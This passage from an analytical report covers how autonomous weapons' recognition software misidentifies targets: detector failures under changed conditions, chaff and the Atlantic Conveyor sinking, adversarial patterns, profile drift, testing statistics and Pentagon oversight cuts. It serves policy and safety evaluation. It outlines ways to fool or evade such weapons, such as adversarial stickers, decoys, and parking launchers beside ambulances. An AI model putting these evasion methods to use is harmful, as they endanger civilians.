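The number of wrong "T-72" labels per tank in the test rose more than sixtyfold, from about 0.004 to 0.27. If the farmland munition's false alarm rate rose by as much, the expected number of false recognitions on its 40-square-kilometre mission would rise from 0.6 to about 40. This is a rough estimate because some of the wrong labels were boxes that overlapped too little with a real tank. The 99.6% is also too favourable, because the test frames came from the same recordings as the training frames. The collection has only one short daytime and one short night-time recording of each vehicle at each distance.

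In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) trained the same detector separately on several collections of thermal drone footage and tested each version on all of them. On the largest collection, 3% of detections were wrong when the training footage came from the same collection, and up to 76% were wrong when it came from another. The test images were the same in both cases, so a different mix of drones and other objects cannot explain the rise.

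Changing the camera also affected the software's scores. For one collection, two cameras filmed the same flights. On the second camera's footage, software trained on that camera scored 0.69 out of 1, while software trained on the first scored 0.46. On the first camera's footage, software trained on the second scored almost as well as software trained on the first. This suggests that engineers cannot predict the effect of changing cameras without testing it.

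The detector missed 12% of drones over water but 68% in urban scenes. False detections were most common in front of buildings, partly because the detector mistook aircraft for drones, an error that would be serious in an air-defence weapon near an airport. It also occasionally mistook on-screen text in some of the footage for drones. When a drone was about as warm as its surroundings, the detector's miss rate rose from 38% to 65%.

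Many of these failures are misses, which lose the attacker a target but don't endanger anyone else. But software that misses most of its targets can also mistake other things for targets. In one pairing of collections, the software missed 99.9% of the drones and about 98% of its few detections were wrong, so a weapon that performed this way would rarely attack, and nearly all of its attacks would be mistakes.

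Software that has learned to recognise cars from street level has trouble from the air because it relies on wheels and doors, which a camera directly overhead cannot see. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) tested detectors that search for any object a user names. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed objects and wrong detections, they scored 0.53 on one collection of aerial images but only 0.12 on another with dense clusters of objects. Rewording the request did not help. Results improved fifteenfold when the researchers cut the list of possible categories from 80 to about three per picture. The software was therefore often picking up useful features but choosing the wrong name, and nobody can give a weapon in flight such a short and accurate list to correct this.

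Two well-known older detectors showed a similar drop, losing 30% and 50% of their performance when researchers switched them from ground-level to drone pictures, according to the survey *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025). Part of that loss probably occurs because people look small from the air, and would remain even with better training.

Vehicle detectors often do worse in cities. In *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained three detectors on three collections of aerial images and tested all nine combinations on 5,453 computer-generated pictures. All nine gave below-average results on urban scenes. Errors are most dangerous there because cities have the most civilian vehicles and bystanders.

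The effect of weather is harder to isolate, because a snowy picture usually shows a different place as well. *Multiple Distribution Shift -- Aerial (MDS-A)* (2025) avoids this problem by using simulated aerial pictures under six weather conditions. Field tests of this sort are scarce. *SULAND v2* (2026), on drones that look for landmines, reports that few studies in that field test detectors under changes in conditions such as soil, vegetation, shadows, season and slope.

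### Hiding a target and offering another one

An enemy can deliberately hide a target with camouflage, smoke or netting so that the weapon fails to detect it. This doesn't directly harm bystanders, but a loitering munition that fails to detect the launcher it is searching for keeps circling with an unused warhead, and more lorries and tractors come into view that it could mistake for the launcher.

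Other deception gives the weapon something else to attack. A dummy tank in an empty field wastes one of the attacker's munitions, but in a village street it draws the warhead down among houses. Ships defend themselves with chaff, a cloud of reflective strips that looks like a large object on radar. Because the cloud isn't solid, a missile that chases it flies through, still working, and may then attack whatever is beyond it.

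Navies use "distraction" chaff to offer a missile false targets before it has locked on to a ship, and "seduction" chaff to draw away a missile that has already locked on. Both are meant to save the ship that fires them, but neither determines where the missile goes next.

### The loss of the Atlantic Conveyor

On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine aircraft launched radar-guided Exocet missiles at a British carrier group. Both missiles hit the *Atlantic Conveyor*, a requisitioned container ship, killing twelve people. The Exocet would probably count as semi-autonomous under the current US definitions, because the pilots picked a ship to attack. However, the missile's seeker determined which ship it hit.

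The usual account is that chaff drew the missiles away from a warship and on to the merchant ship. In Hansard's *HC Deb 25 April 1983 vol 41 cc264-5W* (1983), a British defence minister confirmed to Parliament that the ships had fired chaff and that the missiles "failed to acquire a warship" before locking on to the *Atlantic Conveyor* at the edge of their search area. He did not say that the chaff had caused this. In *Falklands War 1982 Photoss*, a former crew member of the frigate HMS *Ambuscade* writes only that the frigate's chaff "may have diverted" a missile towards the merchant ship.

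The most detailed reconstruction is Brooks (2022), *Was the "Atlantic conveyor" sacrificed to save the British from defeat?*, by an officer who served aboard the *Atlantic Conveyor*. He used the inquiry report, ships' logs and interviews with witnesses. Brooks disputes the British admiral Sandy Woodward's view that the pilots had probably aimed at *Ambuscade*. One pilot reported that they selected the largest of three ships on their radar, which Brooks takes to be the carrier HMS *Hermes*. The catalogue entry for the Ministry of Defence's *Falklands*, a report sent from *Hermes* that evening, also describes the attack as two Exocets fired at the carrier.

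Brooks agrees that the missiles probably searched for a new target after passing through *Ambuscade*'s chaff. A lookout on *Hermes* saw a missile come towards the carrier, then turn and hit the *Atlantic Conveyor*. But nobody could see what the missiles' radars had locked on to, and at one point operators aboard *Hermes* believed it was their own ship.

He found a second possible cause. The *Atlantic Conveyor* had no chaff, so she was meant to point her stern at any missile to look as small as possible. In the last minutes *Hermes* ordered her to turn to a heading of 040 degrees, which exposed her side. Brooks suspects the message was garbled, because a turn of 40 degrees to port would have put her stern to the missiles. Woodward denied that he would have authorised turning her into danger, and Brooks has no record of the intended wording.

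The familiar story is therefore broadly right. Chaff was in the air, and the missiles missed the warships and hit the one large ship nearby that could not defend itself. It is plausible but unproven that chaff diverted them to that ship, and the turn may have mattered as much.

The ship was very probably a lawful target, since her losses, listed in Hansard's *HC Deb 06 July 1982 vol 27 c87W* (1982), included nine helicopters and ammunition. If the pilots were aiming at *Hermes*, the hit would still count as an unintended engagement under the directive. A neutral freighter in the same position might have drawn the same missiles, because the seeker homed on a large radar echo. Designers could reduce that danger by making a missile break off when it loses its first target, but the enemy could then defeat it with a single cloud of chaff.

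Decoys can mislead friendly weapons too. According to Brooks, six anti-aircraft missiles from the other British carrier exploded close to *Hermes* moments later, probably because the ship's chaff had looked like a target.

### Patterns designed to fool software

An enemy can also defeat learned recognition with an adversarial pattern, a printed design calculated by computer to make the system put an object in the wrong class. People may see only an odd paint job.

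In 2018, Anish Athalye and colleagues at MIT made a plastic turtle with a pattern on its shell designed to fool image classifiers. They photographed it a hundred times from different angles, and a standard classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of the pictures and a turtle in two. The same year, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues covered a stop sign with a patterned poster, and an object detector missed the sign in more than 85% of video frames indoors and in 72.5% outdoors. They also made stickers that caused the detector to report objects that were not there.

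So patterns can hide a target or create a false one. The turtle result is more worrying for non-targets because it shows that a harmless object can be made to be classified as a weapon. An enemy might do this to waste an attacker's munitions or to get the attacker blamed for killing civilians.

These figures are hard to apply to a battlefield. Both teams had full access to the software they were attacking, which an army would rarely have unless it captured a munition intact. When Eykholt's team tried the outdoor poster on a second detector, which they had not designed it for, the success rate fell to 40.2%. The camera must also be able to resolve the pattern. The farmland munition's coarse camera would blur most of a finely detailed pattern on a lorry until the munition came much closer.

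A success rate per frame is also different from a success rate per attack. A weapon that detects a tank in one frame out of four may still be able to follow it, but one that attacks after a single confident frame needs to be fooled only once. Neither team tested a weapon, and the software of 2018 is several generations old, so the results show what is possible but are little guide to how often it would work against a current seeker.

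### When the enemy switches to civilian vehicles

A target profile can fail even when no one is trying to fool the sensor. Colijn and Podar imagine a weapon tasked with reducing enemy activity, measured by the sound of gunfire. It attacks building sites and fireworks because they are loud. In another of their examples, a drone ordered to track enemy movements follows aid convoys. These are thought experiments, but the fault is realistic. The software follows its instructions, which omit something their writers would have included if they had thought of it.

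In a more ordinary case, the enemy stops using military lorries. Suppose a commander wants to stop troops from reaching the front along one road. Each day, 20 military lorries carry the troops, and 1,000 civilian vehicles, including 200 minibuses, use the same road. The weapons detect 90% of the vehicles that fit their target profile and mistakenly attack one in a thousand other vehicles, and there are enough weapons to attack every match. With a profile for military lorries, they make 18 correct attacks and one wrong one a day.

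After a week of losses, the enemy starts moving three-quarters of its troops in minibuses. The commander can keep the profile, widen it to include minibuses, or look for a feature that distinguishes the troops' minibuses from civilian ones. Suppose staff notice that 12 of the 15 military minibuses travel in close groups, while only 10 of the 200 civilian ones do.

| Profile | Troop vehicles attacked, out of 20 | Civilian vehicles attacked | Share of attacks that are correct |
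|---|---|---|---|
| Military lorries, before the switch | 18 | 1 | 95% |
| Military lorries, after the switch | 4.5 | 1 | 82% |
| Lorries and all minibuses | 18 | 181 | 9% |
| Lorries and minibuses in groups | 15.3 | 10 | 60% |
| The same, once the troops spread out | 4.5 | 10 | 31% |

Keeping the old profile protects civilians but lets most of the troops through, while widening it to include the troops leads to ten wrong attacks for every right one. The grouping rule is at best a temporary compromise, because the enemy can notice it and space the minibuses out. After that, every minibus the weapons attack under the rule is civilian, perhaps carrying a school trip or several families leaving together. A feature that distinguished soldiers from civilians can come to select only civilians within days, even though the software has not changed.

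The weapons' recognition was equally good throughout. Better cameras would not help much, because the weapons correctly identified the minibuses and the difference is in who is inside. The useful evidence of that is elsewhere, for instance at the barracks where the soldiers get on. Planners might therefore do better by having a person follow particular vehicles from the gate than by rewriting the profile. The ICRC's proposal to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature would in effect limit the commander to the second row.

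It is unlawful to pretend to be a civilian in order to kill or capture an enemy, or to use civilians as cover. But one side's violations do not free the other side from its duties towards civilians, so the commander cannot treat every minibus as a lawful target just because some carry troops.

### Detecting the unfamiliar

One proposed remedy is a second program that checks whether an object resembles anything in the training pictures and stops the attack if it does not. The recognition score alone is not enough, because software that must divide its scores among "rocket launcher", "lorry" and "other" may still give something quite strange a high score for one of them. In 2015, Anh Nguyen and colleagues generated pictures that looked like noise to people, but a widely used classifier identified them as everyday objects with more than 99% confidence.

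Suppose fighting brings refugees on to the farmland, so that 120 of the 600 vehicles the munition examines are overloaded carts and trailers unlike any in its training. If it mistakes 10% of these for launchers, the expected number of false recognitions among them is 12. A check that flagged 80% of unfamiliar vehicles would reduce that to 2.4 if it flagged the misidentified ones at the same rate. It may flag fewer of them, because the resemblance that leads the software to mistake a cart carrying a row of pipes for a launcher may also keep the check from flagging it.

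Published benchmarks support this, since these checks catch grossly different pictures much more reliably than slightly different ones. *Multiple Distribution Shift -- Aerial (MDS-A)* includes tests of detectors with and without rules for catching errors, in weather that differs from their training. Such tests can show whether the rules cope with simulated conditions that the researchers chose, but they give only limited evidence of how the rules would handle conditions chosen by an opponent.

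### Adding sensors

A second sensor helps most when its errors are independent of the first one's, as the earlier calculation showed. An enemy will try to fool both at once. A flat painted dummy tank fools only a camera, but a better one also imitates a real tank's heat and radar echo.

The enemy can also exploit the rule for combining the sensors. Suppose each sensor normally detects 95% of tanks, with a false alarm rate of 1%, and the enemy hides the tanks' heat so well that the thermal sensor detects only 20%. If both sensors must agree, the weapon now detects 19% of the tanks. If either is enough, it still detects 96%, but its false alarm rate is about 2%, twice that of a single sensor, so it would attack 40 of 2,000 other vehicles. A commander whose weapons keep missing tanks will be tempted to switch from requiring both sensors to requiring only one, which puts other vehicles at greater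 risk even though the deception was not aimed at them.

Additional information can also fail for dull reasons, as when a fault silenced the Tornado's friend-or-foe reply in 2003.

### Holding fire

A rule against attacking when the identification is uncertain protects non-targets whether the uncertainty comes from fog, a decoy or a bad target profile. But the rule works only if the weapon detects the uncertainty, and in several of the failures above, including the turtle and the minibuses, the wrong identification received a high confidence score.

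An enemy who notices when a weapon holds fire can also learn how to avoid attack. If munitions never attack vehicles beside an ambulance, crews will park their launchers beside ambulances. If the weapon turns away from unfamiliar shapes, crews can bolt on scrap metal until their vehicle no longer looks like anything in the training pictures. These tricks are easy, and some put civilians in more danger by giving the enemy a reason to stay close to them.

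The attacker is likely to respond by lowering the threshold. Suppose a munition holds fire unless it calculates at least a 98% probability that an object is a launcher, and disguise lowers the score of most real launchers to around 70%. Lowering the threshold to 70% would restore most of the lost attacks, but it would also allow attacks on every innocent vehicle that scores between 70% and 98%. Disguise therefore endangers civilians mainly when the commander responds by lowering the threshold. The commander can instead keep the threshold and lose the targets, or have a person check the doubtful cases.

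### Retraining quickly

Retraining has the best measured results of the four remedies. After finding the types of scene where their detectors were weak, Panev and colleagues added about 2,000 real pictures of each type to the training set. The largest gain was from 81.6% to 95.0%, for a detector whose training set grew by less than 3%. Adding the same number of randomly chosen pictures made two of the three detectors worse in most kinds of scene, so choosing the right pictures mattered more than having extra ones. The gains were measured on the same generated pictures that had revealed the weaknesses, so they may be smaller in the field.

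Labelling can be fast. For the urban pictures, other software proposed about 15,000 boxes around possible vehicles, and a person accepted or rejected each one. At the one second per box that Panev and colleagues cite, this takes a little over four hours, compared with about 70 hours to draw the 9,741 correct boxes by hand. But the boxes only had to be labelled "vehicle". Labelling minibuses as military or civilian requires someone who knows which ones carried troops, however quickly the boxes can be checked.

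An enemy can also interfere with retraining by parking dummies where reconnaissance drones will photograph them, so that the other side trains its software on the images. Nobody has yet measured the retrained software's errors, so the old trial figures no longer apply, and it may need a new review under the directive. If the enemy changes its vehicles every week and retraining, trials and approval together take a month, the software in the field will always be based on images at least a month old.

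## What testing can and cannot prove

The simplest way to measure a weapon's false alarm rate is to show it many non-targets and count how many it selects. Trials with real targets, such as tanks or launchers, measure only the detection rate.

### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose testers show the farmland munition a lorry, tractor or bus in each trial, and it selects none of them. If its true false alarm rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The testers can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below *p* once a weapon with a rate of *p* would have had no more than a 5% chance of such a run. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives

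*n* = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*),

rounded up to a whole trial. For small rates this is about 3/*p*.

| Claim: error rate below | Trials needed with no errors | Trials needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

The last column adds the chance of exactly one error, so the testers need (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> + *np*(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−1</sup> to be at most 0.05. A single error lengthens the test by more than half. If the testers stop at 299 trials with one error, they can claim only that the rate is below about 1.6%.

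Testers also have to decide before they start how many errors they will allow. Suppose they plan 299 trials with no errors allowed, but see one error and extend the test to 473 trials. A weapon with a true error rate of 1% can now pass with no errors in 299 trials or one error in 473, so its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

A weapon can be better than claimed and still be likely to fail this test. A munition that errs once in 2,000 trials has half the claimed error rate of 1 in 1,000, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 trials without an error. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would have to err only about once in 58,000 trials.

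Even a weapon that passes the longest test in the table could still do considerable harm. If a force launches 1,000 munitions and each examines 100 non-targets, they make 100,000 examinations. An error rate of 1 in 10,000 would then produce ten wrong selections on average. Reducing that to one would require an error rate of 1 in 100,000, and demonstrating that rate would take nearly 300,000 trials without an error.

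### Why real trials prove less than the formula suggests

Testers are unlikely to have 3,000 different vehicles. They may have 30 and fly past each 100 times, so the trials are not independent. Survey statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of passes per vehicle and *ρ* is the correlation between passes. If *ρ* is 0.5, the 3,000 passes count as about 59 independent trials. A test with no false alarms then supports a false alarm rate below about 5%, rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 independent trials would support.

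Tests on recorded images have a similar weakness if engineers randomly split one collection into training and test sets, which Colijn and Podar describe as common practice.

Test ranges also lack ordinary civilian life. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini warn that test results predict reliability only if the test cases are statistically representative of real use. They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and calculate how reliable it would be in another. Testers can get closer to real use by flying the camera and software, without a warhead, over public roads, but peacetime traffic does not include refugees on overloaded trailers.

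A representative sample can still miss rare objects. Suppose one non-target in 10,000 is a lorry carrying organ pipes. A test of 2,995 randomly chosen trials has a 74% chance of including no such lorry.

Trials on random scenes do not measure how well a weapon resists an enemy who is trying to fool it. If some arrangement of scrap metal fools the munition once in a million random scenes, ordinary trials will almost certainly miss it, but an enemy who discovers it can build it repeatedly. The Department of Defense recognises the problem and wants sufficient confidence that weapons will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Testers can have a team play the enemy and try to fool the weapon, but that team can try only the tricks it thinks of, and the real enemy can keep looking for others throughout the war. Decoys or unfamiliar scenes can also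 make the error rate in use several times higher than the rate measured in trials.

Engineers then respond to the enemy by changing the software, which weakens the evidence from earlier trials. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can reduce reliability. They think the only way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the new version for a long time without a failure. If engineers retrained the munition every week and wanted to support the 1 in 1,000 claim again each time, they would need about 156,000 failure-free trials a year.

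The department requires testers to confirm that a weapon's algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data" and, after the initial operational tests, to check that later changes have not degraded critical safety features. Testers are supposed to use automated tools, including simulation, whenever feasible. Rerunning the old trials takes little effort and will catch a fault that has returned. But if the engineers adjusted the software to do well on those trials, a second clean result is much weaker evidence than the first.

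### The case against proving very low failure rates by testing

Engineers in civil aviation and nuclear power met these limits decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who starts with no opinion about how often a program fails and then watches it run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without a failure. The probability that it will run for another *t* hours without one is

*t*<sub>0</sub>/(*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*).

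If a munition has flown 1,000 test hours without a wrong selection, the chance that it will fly another 1,000 without one is only 50 percent. Suppose a force then launches 1,000 of these munitions for two hours each. They fly 2,000 hours in total, and the chance of no wrong selection is the 1,000 test hours divided by the 3,000 hours of testing and use combined, or one in three.

Someone who has good reason to trust the program before testing can reach a stronger conclusion, but most of their confidence comes from that prior belief. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the program must have an even chance of running a million hours without failure, and the testers can run only 1,000 hours of tests. They can conclude that the program meets the requirement only if they more or less believed it did before testing.

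Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system whose average time between failures rose from 289 to 1,054 units of running time as engineers removed faults. This less than fourfold improvement took nearly twelve times as much testing, probably because faults that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

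NASA engineers Butler and Finelli expressed the same problem in calendar time in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait an average of 114 years, and a single failure gives only a poor estimate of the failure rate.

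Testers cannot avoid the 29,956 trials by testing two sensors separately, with 299 clean trials each, and multiplying their error rates. The sensors may share errors, and checking that they don't takes about as many joint trials as the testers hoped to save. Butler and Finelli make this objection to systems that run several separately written programs and compare the answers. Littlewood and Strigini explain that such programs tend to fail together because an input that makes one fail is probably difficult, so the others are more likely to fail on it too.

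A manufacturer's good record is limited evidence that its next weapon will be reliable. If its last eight weapons all met their reliability targets and nothing else is known, the estimated chance that the ninth will is (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 90%. This assumes the ninth is similar to the others, which is doubtful if it is the first to use learned recognition.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but also states that extremely high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

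How far this applies to weapons depends on the error rate that officials require, and few people would ask for one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because the sophisticated technology that protects their users from the enemy also makes faults more likely. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which looks back at their earlier paper, they also complain that readers wrongly credit them with setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The level of reliability that testers can demonstrate depends on the system, the available evidence and the budget.

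Butler and Finelli allow an exception that matters for recognition software. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, even the one-in-a-billion demonstration takes only about 16 months. A munition examines perhaps a hundred non-targets in a mission, and a computer can score that many stored pictures in seconds, so it can easily run 30,000 trials. The hard part is finding 30,000 sufficiently different pictures of the right kind of place and having someone establish what each one shows.

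In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND research institute, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the trial-count formula to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were at least as safe, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. This would take a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, about 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times more common than deaths, so a few million miles without one could be enough to show that driverless cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

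Their mileage figures don't apply to weapons, but the comparison with injuries does. Testing can show how a weapon handles common non-targets long before it can show how it handles rare ones, even if the rare mistakes do the most harm.

### Simulation and lists of scenes

In a simulator, testers can place a school bus beside a launcher, change the light, season and camera angle, and repeat the attack a million times without endangering anyone. They also know what every object is, because they put it there. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that doubts about the test equipment then became more important. Those doubts include whether the simulator behaves like the real world and whether the program that marks each answer right or wrong can be trusted.

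Running more simulations does not remove such doubts. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the simulated infrared images lack some feature of real ones that affects recognition. If the simulator is the only evidence, confidence in the result cannot rise much above 90%, whether the testers run ten thousand trials or ten billion. They can raise it further only by comparing the simulator with real flights.

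Simulators can also concentrate on dangerous moments. In 2023, Shuo Feng and colleagues reported that a simulator that trained the surrounding cars to create risky situations could evaluate driving software 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary test-driving. The method corrects for how rare each situation is on real roads. Traffic records make this correction possible for cars, but nobody has comparable records for predicting how often, in a future war, a lorry full of pipes will drive through an area where a launcher is hidden.

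Testers can also list the conditions that might matter and check that the trials cover them. Ten conditions with four possible values each, such as four kinds of weather and four kinds of ground, give just over a million combinations. Testers cannot run them all, but a few dozen well-chosen trials can include every pair of values at least once. There is some evidence that this works for ordinary software. In 2004, Richard Kuhn and colleagues at the US standards agency NIST studied failure reports from several kinds of program and found no failure that required more than six conditions to occur together.

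Learned software has many more ways to fail. In 2018, Yuchi Tian and colleagues added effects such as rain, fog and blur to road pictures and found thousands of wrong steering decisions by three of the best networks from a driverless-car competition. Testing many conditions is a good way to find such faults, but it doesn't give an error rate, because testers choose scenes for variety and not in proportion to how often they occur. The tests also cover only conditions that somebody thought of, so they can miss unexpected objects that the software would misidentify.

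### What a formal proof can cover

Formal verification replaces trials with a mathematical proof that a program has some property for every possible input. It suits limits on use particularly well because engineers can write them as precise rules. For a geographic limit, the rule is that the program never sends the command to attack if the estimated position is outside the approved area. The position is a pair of coordinates and the area is a shape with known corners, so a proof tool can check that no path through the program breaks the rule. Limits on time or on the number of attacks are equally easy to state.

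The proof applies only to the estimated position. Engineers can build a margin for navigation error into the programmed boundary, but they have to measure that error, and an enemy who jams or fakes the satellite signals can make it larger.

Such a rule cannot use the word "civilian", because a proof needs terms defined by the program's inputs, and those inputs often don't show whether someone is a civilian. If a minibus full of soldiers and one full of schoolchildren produce the same picture, the program must give the same answer for both. Engineers could define "civilian" as anything that scores below the threshold for a launcher and prove that the weapon never attacks it, but this would prove only that the weapon follows its own classification.

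Mathematical proof can still help with some learned software. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University examined small neural networks that advise drones on avoiding collisions. They proved that the networks had several desirable properties, and found an input for which one network violated another desirable property. The networks had five inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, so the researchers could state in numbers what the advice should be. For software that labels camera pictures of 10,000 pixels, engineers can usually prove only narrower claims, such as that no slight change in brightness would alter the label of one particular picture. A person still has to say what that picture shows, and the proof does not cover other pictures.

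In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini warned that a proof may contain a mistake, and that even a correct proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. By 2011 they thought the tools had improved, but complained that nobody was collecting evidence on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

In 2015, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA let professional hackers attack an uncrewed helicopter after engineers had formally verified its core software. The hackers started with access to one part of the helicopter's computer but could not take over the flight controls. The result is encouraging for keeping intruders out and keeping a weapon within its limits, neither of which requires the software to recognise people.

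### What combat use can add

Real use exposes a weapon to conditions that no test range has, including an enemy trying to win and civilians going about their lives. It can also produce a lot of data. Waymo, an American robotaxi company, reports that its cars have had 841 fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. That implies about 185 crashes instead of just over 1,000. These are the company's own figures, but they show how data from real use can answer a question about injuries much sooner than test-driving alone.

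Waymo can make this calculation because it knows how far its cars have driven, people report crashes, and there are good statistics on human drivers. Combat provides little of this information. Analysts may not know how many non-targets a weapon examined and left alone, because a loitering munition destroys its recordings along with itself. A radio link can transmit the recordings first, but not if the enemy is jamming it.

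In Iraq, the Patriot wrongly shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,000 coalition sorties. This record is unusual because the coalition counted its own flights. If the sorties were independent, which they were not entirely, the 95% upper limit on the rate would be about one in 6,500. Even a whole air campaign leaves the rate uncertain by a factor of three, and the result applies only to that system in that war.

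Forces may also fail to count their mistakes. In 2017, the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal reported on their visits to the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq. They found that one in five of the coalition strikes they identified had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Analysts who relied on the attackers' reports would have counted many of the deadly strikes as trials without civilian deaths. People had chosen those targets, but nothing suggests that an air force would find it easier to count the errors of autonomous weapons.

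When investigators inspect the site of an attack, their findings can correct test results, as they did for Israel's M85 bomblets in Lebanon. The basic drawback of learning from combat is that the correction comes too late for the people who live among the bomblets. Learning this way is most useful if forces first use a weapon in small numbers and under tight limits, record what it examines, and investigate the results before they use it more widely.

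### The office that checks the tests

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, have long argued for stating precisely what a test is meant to support. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions, so developers have to make explicit claims and back them with evidence. A claim such as "By day, over farmland, from less than a kilometre away, the munition selects fewer than one in 1,000 civilian vehicles" might be explicit enough, but "99.9% accurate" would not. In a 2023 report on AI for the Air Force, the Academies recommended that the service put a senior officer or civilian executive in charge of the particular problems of testing AI.

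Within the Pentagon, much of this work falls to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is separate from the programmes that build the weapons. In December 2024, the office issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The Department of Defense's autonomous weapons directive also makes the office responsible for overseeing realistic test standards, approving operational test plans for the largest programmes, and setting standards for the data that forces collect after fielding. For the weapons it oversees, the office must judge whether the tests give enough confidence that developers have minimised the probability and consequences of failure.

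Five months after the manual appeared, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office cut from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). He said an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require, and he expected the cuts to save over $300 million a year. He also ended most contract support, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (2025) puts at 100 to 200 people.

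Some accounts say the order cut 126 posts to 30, starting from 126 instead of 94 because they count the civilian posts the office had authority to fill, not the people in them. Numbers had risen to 45 by September 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), which draws on a review by Congress's auditors. The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes to 173 and covered only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast track to fielding.

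Auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) concluded that the cuts had reduced the testing office's capacity to oversee testing even for the 173 programmes left. Staff told the auditors that they each had more programmes than before. A letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), citing the same review, adds that the testing office lost the senior civilians who had given it more equal standing with the military leaders of weapon programmes. The Pentagon's responsible-AI office was also short of staff, having filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*.

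The Pentagon still tests its weapons. The Army, Navy and Air Force have their own test teams, and the directive requires realistic tests of autonomous weapons whether or not the central office oversees them. But fewer people outside the programmes now have time to ask whether 3,000 trials used 3,000 different vehicles or the same 30 repeatedly. The reduction matters most for weapons that change often, because someone has to review the evidence again for each new version before senior officials rely on it.

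The public can also see less of the test results. On 30 July 2026, the office restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). Readers now need a military identity card, which the government issues only after an FBI background check. The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered details into a profile of American weaknesses.

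That concern is reasonable, because a published list of the scenes in which a munition fails would help anyone building decoys. But the reports were already unclassified, and officials could withhold such a list while still publishing how many non-targets they had tested the weapon against and how many errors they had found. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) notes that the office has a legal duty to publish its annual reports online, and that members of Congress have demanded an explanation.

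The GAO's yearly assessment of major weapon programmes is the other main public source, though in 2026 defence officials blocked the release of the GAO's separate report on the F-35 fighter. The Pentagon had briefly taken the test office's reports off its website once before, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but still gave printed copies to news organisations.

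## How officials decide that the evidence is enough

In the United States, several offices share the job of judging whether a weapon's test results justify using it in war. Suppose a company designs a loitering munition to hunt air-defence radars along an enemy coast. The munition carries a library of enemy radar signals, searches a set area for up to 40 minutes and attacks one radar, and an operator can call it off over a data link. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires senior officials to approve it before formal development and again before fielding, because it selects its own targets and is not a defensive weapon.

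| Step | Who decides | What they consider |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | The programme's engineers and managers, with more senior officials for larger risks | What could go wrong, how badly and how often |
| Legal review | Military lawyers, with the Pentagon's general counsel | Whether the weapon is lawful |
| Approval for formal development | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The design, the plan of use and the plans for testing |
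| Approval for fielding | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman | Test results, training, safety features and monitoring |
| Monitoring | The service that owns the weapon, with the research under secretary and the testing office | Whether changes call for new tests |

### Hazard analysis under Military Standard 882E

The safety work must follow Military Standard 882E, the Pentagon's general method for safety engineering since 2012. Engineers list everything about the munition that could cause unintended death, injury or damage, such as an attack on an airport radar. They rate each hazard for severity and probability, look for ways to reduce the risk, and check that these measures work. An official then has to accept whatever risk remains.

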